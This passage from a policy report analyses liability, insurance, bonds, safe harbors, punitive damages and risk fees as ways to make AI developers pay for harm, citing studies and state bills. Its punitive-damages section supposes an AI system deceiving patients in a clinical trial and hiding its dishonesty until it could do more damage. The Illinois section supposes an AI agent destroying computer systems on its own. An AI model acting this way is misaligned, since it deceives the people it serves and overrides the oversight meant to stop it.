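Many of these firms were tiny. A fifth of Texas drillers had less than $27,000 in annual revenue. The smallest four fifths produced about 5% less oil and gas once the rule applied to them, partly because they transferred some of their wells to other firms.

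Pollution fell after the law took effect. Boomhower estimates that departing drillers left 65% fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69%. These estimates are less certain than those for departures because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. But Texas changed few other drilling rules at the time, and most of those changes were procedural. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%.

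Part of the improvement came from small drillers with the worst records leaving and larger firms with better records taking over most of their production. Similar rules might keep out AI start-ups that have little money and poor safeguards. The study is weaker evidence about the largest AI developers, since the largest drillers hardly changed. Texas insurers also had access to years of records from thousands of similar firms, which AI insurers don't have.

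Firms can still escape a liability by selling it before it comes due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells often pass to firms with less revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. A smaller firm may run an old well more cheaply, but the sale can also free a rich company from the cleanup. An AI developer could likewise sell an aging model to a company that could not pay for the harm the model caused. In an interview for Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommended requiring an adequate bond from the start of a well's life. The AI equivalent would be a bond posted at release that stays in place when the model is sold.

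Governments often set bonds too low. A Texas company with 100 or more wells posts $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, but plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Increases may not last. In 2024, the federal government raised the bond for all of a company's wells on federal land in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. According to Oil and Gas Watch's *Trump Administration proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers* (2026), the Trump administration proposed returning it to $25,000 two years later.

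Small firms may be unable to get a bond at any price. M&K Oil tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond, but no surety would sell it one, so it had to post the full amount in cash, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). Wyoming responded with a pool that backs companies as a group. A pool makes it easier for small firms to enter the market, but if it charges every member the same fee, careful members pay for careless ones. Michigan's flat-fee fund for leaking fuel tanks had that weakness and became insolvent.

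### Parents, lenders and shareholders

Courts could also make a parent company pay when its subsidiary can't. In the release example, this would raise the safeguard's value from $10.5m back to $125m. A parent can monitor its subsidiary well because it usually appoints the managers and can see the records. The study of toxic emissions after *Bestfoods* supports the idea, since subsidiaries polluted more once their parents faced less liability. But a parent could respond by selling the subsidiary or keeping less money in its own accounts.

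Lenders are further from the developer's daily work, and *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that making them liable can increase the number of accidents. Suppose a start-up borrows $50m and will be worth $100m in a year, unless it causes an accident that destroys the company and does $400m of harm to others. The chance of an accident is 10%, and a safeguard would cut it to 5%.

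A lender with no liability has to be repaid about $56m when all goes well, to make up for the times when it gets nothing. The owners keep the other $44m and want to avoid losing it in an accident. If the lender is liable for the harm, it also has to recover the damages it pays, which average $40m. It then needs $100m when all goes well, which is everything the start-up will have. The owners no longer lose anything in an accident, so they have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

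This happens because the lender cannot tell whether the start-up has the safeguard. If it could, it would ask for only about $74m from a start-up that had the safeguard. The owners would then expect to make $25m by installing it, which equals the safeguard's value to society. Lender liability therefore makes most sense for lenders that can inspect a developer's safeguards and make them a condition of the loan.

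Pitchford finds that when lenders can't see how much care owners take, the best rules make lenders pay for only part of the harm or require owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money. Partial liability gives lenders a reason to insist that owners invest more, without raising the cost of the loan so much that owners have nothing to lose. In a 2001 reply to critics under the same title, Pitchford added that the harmful effect of lender liability is weaker when there are deep pockets or the lender has strong bargaining power.

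In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay any damages the company cannot, each in proportion to their shares. After the catastrophe in the release example, $950bn would remain unpaid, and someone with 1% of the shares would owe $9.5bn. If shareholders could together pay another $350bn, the safeguard would be worth its $300m price. Investors would have reason to sell shares in a developer they thought reckless, and the falling share price would put pressure on its managers.

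Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, objected in 1992 that the shares would end up with investors whom courts could not reach, such as foreign funds or companies with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman's plan would stop shareholders from avoiding liability by selling at the last minute, because it holds liable whoever owned the shares when the company learned that large claims were likely. But it would not stop investors who were out of reach from the start from avoiding liability. Suing thousands of small shareholders would also be expensive, although this would be less of a problem for a developer with a few very rich owners.

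### Making competitors pay

Friedman proposes that when a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should cover the rest. Together they have more money than any single developer, and they know better than most lenders what a dangerous model looks like. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, which make the remaining insurers pay the policyholders of one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

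Suppose there are five developers like the one in the release example, each with $50bn. After a catastrophe, victims could collect $250bn instead of $50bn. The developer that caused it would lose $50bn either way, so the safeguard is still worth only $125m to that developer. But installing it would save each of the other four $25m on average, so together they would gain by contributing up to $100m to its cost. The safeguard is therefore worth $225m to the five developers combined. With eight developers, the total would be $300m.

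Nearly all of the added incentive therefore depends on whether competitors can influence one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in models. They might also form mutual insurers, as many large law firms have, and give better cover to members that take more precautions. None of this will happen if developers rarely lose in court, because they would have little reason to fear one another's damages.

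Companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices, slow down together or shut out newcomers. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. Even if the exemption were limited to safety, regulators would still find it hard to tell a safety standard from a barrier to entry. Developers may also refuse to show rivals their most valuable secrets, and an audit that leaves out those secrets may miss the danger.

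A careful developer might fairly object to paying for a careless one. Basing each developer's share on its risk is meant to address this objection, but the figures Friedman suggests mostly measure size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one. Measuring risk better would require the same information about safeguards that insurers find hard to get.

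Spreading the cost could also make each developer less careful. Friedman's main protection against this is that the others would pay nothing until the developer at fault had run out of money. If the government wanted to keep that developer in business, it could instead make the others' payments a loan to the developer. A remaining weakness is that a disaster could make all the developers poorer at once, because turning the public against AI would reduce the value of the companies that had to pay.

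### Trout's mandate for catastrophes

Trout proposes combining compulsory insurance with monitoring by competitors. Only the few developers with the most advanced models would have to buy cover, and only for catastrophic risks named in the law. Each would need about $2bn or more of cover. Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength, and they could not exclude chemical, biological and nuclear harms or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement by using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

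Trout contrasts this with a broader law that would require many AI companies to carry around $100m of cover for all kinds of harm. Several insurers would compete to sell these policies, perhaps too cheaply, and would exclude catastrophes if they could. The biggest companies would use captives (insurers they own themselves), which would do little to correct overconfidence or the pressure to race.

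Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide more than about $500m of cover. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. Nuclear power companies in the United States already have a mutual. A mutual should cost less because it returns any surplus to its members, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. If five developers owned it equally and it had no reserves, a $2bn claim would cost each of them $400m. Four of them would be paying for another developer's accident, so members would have a reason to monitor one another that they would not have if each used a captive, an insurer owned by a single developer.

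The required cover is too small for pricing alone to have much effect. For the developer in the release example, perfectly priced cover of $2bn would raise the safeguard's value only from $125m to $126m, and with a fixed premium the value would fall to $105m. For a developer with $1bn of assets, priced cover would triple the value from $10.5m to $31.5m, still far below $300m. At the largest developers, the mandate would therefore have to work mainly through inspections, conditions on cover and safety research.

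Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing apply here because insurers may not be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout answers that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that an insurer can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic protections.

Other critics fear that insurers would lobby to weaken liability law, or that lawmakers would rely on insurers and never build a capable regulator. Trout cites a study that found insurers had little influence on the major limits on lawsuits passed in the 1970s and 1980s. Trout also points out that insurers have sometimes pushed for stricter rules, as they did with airbags. But Trout concedes that if developers are liable only for falling below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer for all of them can save money by keeping that standard low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

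Weil would apply compulsory insurance more widely, to any harm that private insurers could realistically pay for. Weil suggests adding this requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed safety auditors. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

### Caps on liability

A legal cap on damages can undo what these rules achieve. Its defenders say it makes a risk easier to insure. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm, because developers and insurers probably stop adding precautions once the possible loss is large enough. In the release example, though, the developer buys the safeguard only if $400bn is at stake, so with a cap of even $200bn, it wouldn't buy it under any of these rules. A cap makes no difference only if it is higher than the most victims could collect.

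The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 caps a company's liability for damages from a spill, but the cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or if its violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill. When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the cap for an offshore well was $75m, on top of the full cost of the cleanup. A federal fund, paid for mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, can compensate victims beyond the cap. Trout warns that funds of this kind give companies no reason to be careful, because the tax is the same for all of them.

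BP, which operated the well, waived the cap soon after the spill. In 2014, a federal judge found it grossly negligent. By early 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65bn, including the cleanup and penalties that the cap never covered. It sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and spread some of the payments over many years. A large company can therefore survive paying far more for one accident than the $10bn severe harm in the release example, while a small driller with the same well would have gone bankrupt.

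The table shows how a $1bn cap would affect the developer in the release example, under strict liability and without insurance.

| Rule | Value of the $300m safeguard to the developer | Expected damages it still pays afterward |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $125m | $125m |
| $1bn cap | $10.5m | $10.5m |
| $1bn cap, lost if the developer skips the safeguard | $239.5m | $10.5m |

A liability cap that the developer can lose makes the required safeguard worth almost twice as much to the developer as unlimited liability does. But once the developer has bought the safeguard, it pays for less than 2% of the $600m of residual risk and has little reason to do more. An optional further safeguard that halved the residual risk would be worth $62.5m to the developer without a cap but only about $5m with one.

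Such a cap also protects a company more when there are fewer rules to break. Offshore drilling has detailed federal regulations, and after a serious accident investigators may well find that the company violated one. AI has few comparable rules, so a developer could cause a disaster without violating any and keep its cap.

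## Should meeting safety rules excuse a developer from liability?

A safe harbor is a rule that excuses or reduces a company's liability if the company has met stated requirements. The cap on oil spill liability is one kind, since a company can lose it by breaking a safety rule. Safe harbors differ greatly in how much liability they remove.

Under a full shield, a developer that followed the safety rules owes its victims nothing. A cap limits what it owes. Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes that a compliant developer was careful until the victim produces evidence that it was not. Compliance can also be just one piece of evidence for the jury to weigh, which is how US courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations.

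### What immunity does to the release example

If the developer can pay for all the harm it causes and victims always win their lawsuits, it buys the $300m safeguard. That leaves $600m of expected harm, so the total cost to society is $900m. Now suppose the law offers immunity to any developer that adopts a $50m package of tests and reports, which cuts the risk by 5%. The developer buys only the package, because it then pays $50m in total instead of $900m. Expected harm is $1,140m, all of which falls on victims, and the total cost to society is $1,190m.

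The package is worth having, since it costs $50m and prevents $60m of harm, but society loses because immunity removes the developer's reason to do more. Adding the $300m safeguard to the package would prevent another $570m of harm. The table shows what adding the safeguard would be worth to the developer under each kind of safe harbor, based on assumed chances that victims would win.

| What compliance earns | What victims can still recover | Value of adding the $300m safeguard |
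|---|---|---|
| Full shield | Nothing | $0 |
| $1bn cap | Up to $1bn for each disaster | $10m |
| Rebuttable presumption | Full damages in half of cases | $285m |
| Use as evidence | Full damages in nine cases out of ten | $513m |

Only the developer in the last row buys the safeguard. The presumption falls just short, but the developer would buy the safeguard if victims could overcome the presumption in more than about 53% of cases.

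Under negligence, a careful developer already owes nothing for its residual risk, so a shield deprives victims of less compensation than it would under strict liability. The shield would change nothing if regulators required the same care as a court, but it would matter a great deal if the rule required only the $50m package and a court would have required the $300m safeguard.

### The case for a shield

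A developer cannot know what a jury will consider reasonable several years after a release, so it may hold back a useful model or pay for tests that do little except help its defense in court. A clear rule that shields developers from liability if they comply removes that uncertainty.

Regulators may also judge safety better than juries. A jury sees the person a product injured but not the people it helped, while a regulator can consider both and employ specialists.

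Immunity can also persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme and disclose what they know. This argument is strongest where liability is weak. If victims win only a quarter of the time, the developer with $50bn of assets faces expected damages of $62.5m. The $50m package would reduce those damages by only about $3m, so the developer does not buy it without immunity. With immunity, it spends $50m to avoid $62.5m in damages. Expected harm falls by $60m, so society gains $10m after the cost of the package. Victims end up slightly worse off, because they lose $62.5m of expected compensation in exchange for the $60m reduction in harm.

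But immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes. This developer would not spend $300m on the larger safeguard to avoid $62.5m of damages, so lawmakers could not get it to adopt that safeguard by offering immunity. They would have to require the safeguard, and then they would have no need to offer immunity.

Some evidence from other industries favors liability shields. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) studied a US program that has moved most vaccine injury claims from manufacturers to a public fund since 1988. They found that vaccine prices fell without a measurable loss of safety. However, injured people could still claim from the fund, and regulators had to approve each vaccine before it could be sold.

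Removing a manufacturer's liability can make a product safer if its users control much of the danger. A 1994 law exempted makers of small aircraft from most claims over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. A business that uses an AI model might also take more care, but a hospital that criminals attack with someone else's model has much less control over the danger.

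### Why regulation and liability work better together

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more about their own risks than regulators do, while regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to AI developers.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, published the same year, Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator with limited information has to set one standard for companies that pose different risks. Suppose ten developers could each buy a $300m safeguard. It would prevent $600m of harm at each of three developers, but only $100m at each of the other seven, whose models are less capable. If the regulator cannot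 tell them apart, it should not require the safeguard, because society would gain $900m from the three and lose $1.4bn on the seven.

If liability makes every developer pay for more than half of the harm it causes, only the three dangerous ones will buy the safeguard. But if meeting the regulator's lower standard excused all ten from liability, none would buy it, and society would lose the $900m.

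In Shavell's model, the best minimum standard is lower when liability also applies than when regulation is used alone. A regulator that grants immunity should therefore set a higher standard than one that leaves liability in place. Policymakers also have to rely more on regulation for catastrophes whose damages a developer could not pay.

### Medical devices and drugs

US law shields the makers of some medical devices from some injury claims, but generally not the makers of brand-name drugs. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest device review, which took its staff an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state claims that would have required a safer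 device than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if a maker broke the FDA's requirements.

The Court reached the opposite result a year later in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine lost an arm after Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan, injected at a clinic, entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not barred state claims over drugs the way it had for devices. Wyeth could also have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market, and that manufacturers knew more than the agency about their products, especially as new risks emerged.

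In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that after *Riegel*, device makers filed more applications for premarket approval for high-risk types of device, relative to low-risk ones. This supports the claim that immunity can draw companies into a demanding review. They measured applications rather than injuries, so the finding does not settle whether patients became safer.

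Products also change after their first approval. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market as a modification of an approved device. Doctors had implanted it in more than 200,000 patients by the time Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because it could fracture. A federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' lawsuits, although Medtronic later agreed to pay up to $268m to settle thousands of claims. AI developers update their models far more often, so a liability shield based on one review could soon protect a very different product.

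### What the AI bills offer

| Measure | What compliance earns the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, first version | Immunity from most injury and property claims | Replaced in 2025 |
| California SB 813, amended version | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Dropped |
| California SB 813, final version | No protection from liability | Law |
| Federal RISE Act | Immunity when professionals use the model | Not passed |
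| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest disasters | Stalled |
| Illinois SB 315 | No protection from liability | Passed |
| Connecticut's pilot | Evidence to use in private lawsuits | Starts October 2027 |

Under the original version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed private organizations to certify AI models and applications, and certification would have blocked any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product,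 so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose.

The bill's author agreed to replace this defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption might have changed few cases, since a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would also have been largely irrelevant to strict liability.

Later versions dropped the presumption too. SB 813 became law in September 2026, and the summary of the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits. California has until January 2028 to take steps toward choosing and regulating independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. A good assessment may help a developer win customers, but it doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

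The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, testing and known weaknesses, and keep it up to date. The professional would remain liable. There is more reason to protect developers in these cases than when a model harms strangers, because professionals can often check its advice.

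The shield could still leave the developer paying for almost none of the harm from bad medical advice. Patients could sue the hospital but not the developer, and the hospital's contract with the developer might limit what the hospital could recover. The Act would not affect liability for the cyberattacks in the release example, because they do not arise from a professional serving a client.

### Illinois and the largest disasters

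Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, was unusual in protecting developers from liability only for very large harms. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100m. It defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

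Under the bill, a developer would have been liable for such a harm only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. In return, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a summary of its test results. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and risk thresholds, but the bill set no minimum level of safety. A developer would not have lost the protection merely by abandoning the monitoring it had promised to do after release. It also did not have to publish either document for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

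A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. It did not have to pass the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, so this route might have required little new work from them.

The $1bn threshold would also have rewarded developers for failing to contain a disaster. Suppose an AI agent starts destroying computer systems on its own. Victims can sue for the full amount if the developer stops it after $900m of damage, but the developer owes nothing if the damage passes $1bn.

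OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. It told Wired that it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in the same article, said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities.

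In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. It said it had been silent on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement (testimony quoted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier praise for the bill's approach, since the safe harbor was the bill's central provision. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

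Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it will require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not shield developers from existing claims.

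SB 315 contains what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a safe harbor. A developer can meet the Illinois requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if that standard requires audits at least as strict. California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition. These provisions spare developers from following overlapping rules, but they do not excuse anyone from paying damages. Under SB 3444, by contrast, following another government's rules would have given a developer immunity from victims' claims.

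### Connecticut's pilot and the independence of verifiers

Connecticut will let developers use independent verification in court, but only as evidence. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five verification organizations for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. A developer sued for injury or property damage can show the court that its model passed, but only if the state had approved the verifier to assess that kind of harm. For example, passing a test for biological risks would not help in a case about a cyberattack.

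The developer cannot use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that support in court and a trusted seal will encourage companies to volunteer. The legal advantage may be small, because courts already often admit evidence that a company followed safety standards. For the same reason, the pilot leaves developers almost as exposed to liability as before.

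Even this modest reward depends on honest verifiers. Weil compares private verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. Weil replies that its early backers were fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

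An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some factories for a different system. Their auditors were randomly assigned, were paid from a central fund, and knew that others might check their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

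Governments could assign and pay AI verifiers in the same way, although checking a model is harder than measuring smoke. Independence matters more as the legal reward grows. In the release example, a certificate of immunity is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer that would otherwise pay for all the harm, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier.

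### Rewarding compliance without immunity

Lawmakers could encourage developers to join a safety scheme by having courts presume that a developer outside it was careless unless it proves otherwise. Suppose this raises victims' chance of winning against the $50bn developer from 25% to 50%, while developers inside the scheme get no special protection. Staying out then costs the developer $125m in expected damages. Joining costs about $109m ($50m for the package and $59m in expected damages), so the developer joins.

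A full shield would also have led this developer to buy the package, but it would have left victims with nothing. Here victims keep their claims, so the developer still saves money on damages if it makes its model safer than the scheme requires.

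## How can a developer be charged for a catastrophe no one could pay for?

In the release example, a $300m safeguard prevents $600m of expected harm. Without the safeguard, the developer would pay for only $125m of that harm, even if it had no immunity and victims always won in court. The other $475m is expected catastrophe damage beyond the developer's $50bn of assets (0.05% of $950bn). The safeguard therefore costs the developer $175m more than it saves, so the developer needs at least that much extra reward before it will buy it.

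Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Any charge for this harm has to come before it occurs, since nobody can collect the money afterward.

### Punitive damages for warning harms

Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also use them to charge for risk. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system deceives patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system revealed its dishonesty this way, because a system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the responsible companies pay for that larger risk as well as for the patients'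 injuries.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm from the system for which courts could collect damages. The last ratio adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the catastrophe risk, the elasticity E_P is 1. If they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity for all the harms counted in C_T.

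In the release example without the safeguard, N is $950m (0.1% of $950bn), C_P is the $10bn severe harm, and C_T is $200m (2% of $10bn). Only one type of smaller harm can occur, so the last ratio is 1. Punitive damages are therefore $47.5bn, and the total award is $57.5bn, or 5.75 times the loss.

The developer has only $50bn, but the threat of liability still leads it to buy the safeguard. By halving the chance of the severe harm, the safeguard saves the developer $500m in expected awards, plus $25m on the catastrophe, for a total of $525m.

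This result depends on C_T being the harm expected at release. Weil defines it that way, but also suggests that a court could instead measure the harm the system had done by the time it left the market. In this case that would be $10bn, and punitive damages would fall to $950m. The developer would face only a 2% chance of paying them, so the safeguard would be worth about $139m. The two measures give similar results only when some smaller harm is almost certain to occur.

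The limit on the developer's assets causes another problem. The table compares the $300m safeguard with two narrower measures. It also includes a yearly fee (explained in the section on fees below) for the uncollectable risk.

| What the measure halves | Gain to society | Value to the developer under ordinary damages | With punitive damages | With a risk fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks | $600m | $125m | $525m | $600m |
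| Only the catastrophe risk | $500m | $25m | $350m | $500m |
| Only the severe-harm risk | $100m | $100m | $500m | $100m |

The last measure makes warnings rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, but punitive damages make it worth five times more to the developer than to society. Because warnings are rarer, the award for each severe harm should rise to $105bn under the formula. The developer cannot pay more than $50bn, so it saves money by having fewer warnings.

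In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to eliminate warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil proposes giving the elasticity heavy weight. When a model causes several types of harm, this helps by attaching more of the punitive damages to those most closely related to the catastrophe, but it makes no difference here because there is only one type of harm.

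### What a court would have to estimate

A jury would need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and test whether it has the abilities each requires. They would then estimate how likely the system was to use those abilities, multiply each probability by the harm, and add up the results. The total would be a minimum, since the experts could miss some of the ways.

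The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release. An accident may prove that a model was dangerous, but the developer did not have that evidence when it released the model. An accident can also lower the remaining risk, because the developer will probably withdraw the model.

Underestimates would matter more than overestimates. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at a tenth of its true level, the award would fall to $14.75bn and the safeguard would be worth $173m, too little for the developer to buy it. If the jury put the chance ten times too high, the developer would still pay at most $50bn.

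US law may not allow such awards. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and that when compensation is large, punitive damages equal to it may be the most the Constitution permits. Under that stricter limit, the total award for the severe harm would be $20bn and the safeguard would be worth $225m. The developer would not buy it, because that takes a total award of at least $27.5bn. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's damages would charge developers for harm that people had not yet suffered.

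Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also raises the constitutional problem and doubts that courts would produce consistent estimates. Developers might decide that spending on lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safeguards. The threat of liability also deters less if victims seldom win. If they have a one-in-four chance, the safeguard's value falls from $525m to $131m.

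Smaller harms must also be much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 smaller harms for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times what a developer and its insurers could pay. With only ten per catastrophe, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks. The release example has 20 severe harms for each catastrophe. After paying compensation for each one, the developer has $40bn left for punitive damages, so the 20 together can cover $800bn of the $950bn that would otherwise go unpaid.

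### A fee for the risk itself

A government could instead charge developers for the risk before any accident happens. In the release example, the yearly fee would be $950m without the safeguard and $475m with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $475m in fees and $125m in expected damages, a total of $600m, which is its full value to society.

A fee would also counter some of the ways developers could put money out of victims' reach. If the developer released the model through a subsidiary with $1bn of assets, its expected damages would fall to $21m, but the fee would rise to $1.179bn because more of the harm would be uncollectable. The total would still be $1.2bn.

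Trout proposes a compulsory program of this kind for developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay for each run, and the government would reset the rates regularly, perhaps every year. To estimate the risk, it would survey independent experts and the developers.

The survey would reward honesty through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely, but the average prediction was 20%. That answer earns the natural logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41. The other answer, which 70% gave and 80% predicted, earns about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expects their honest answer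 to be the one that others underestimate.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would survey mostly independent experts, and might ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk from its competitors' models. Even honest experts can also be badly wrong, because a survey can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

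| Estimated chance of catastrophe (true chance 0.1%) | Fee without the safeguard | Value of the safeguard to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $95m | $173m |
| 0.04% | $380m | $315m |
| 0.1% | $950m | $600m |
| 1% | $9.5bn | $4.9bn |

The developer buys the safeguard as long as the estimate is more than about 37% of the true risk, so a fee can work even if the estimate is much too low. An estimate that is too high can stop a worthwhile release. If the fee with the safeguard were $4.75bn, the developer would not release a model worth $3bn to it, even though the safeguard and the remaining expected harm would together cost society only $900m.

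The fee also has to fall when a developer adds a safeguard. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and suggests survey questions about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended on nothing else, the safeguard would still be worth only $125m. Trout criticizes the US government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants for the same flaw. They depended on a plant's maximum power output, so its owner had no reason to run it more safely. A fee based on computing power could still discourage excessive activity, as a premium based on a developer's size could.

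Trout would spend the money on safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $31.25m each, the project would receive $500m, including $375m from the government. This would give developers less reason to leave the research to one another.

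### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay them a yearly return called a coupon. If an event defined in the contract (the trigger) occurred, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go toward paying for the damage.

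The bond could pay out after a court judgment, which would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. It could also pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, but it is hard to specify in advance which measurements mean that a catastrophe has happened. A bond that paid out when losses across the whole industry passed a threshold would avoid disputes about whose model was responsible, but it would also make careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

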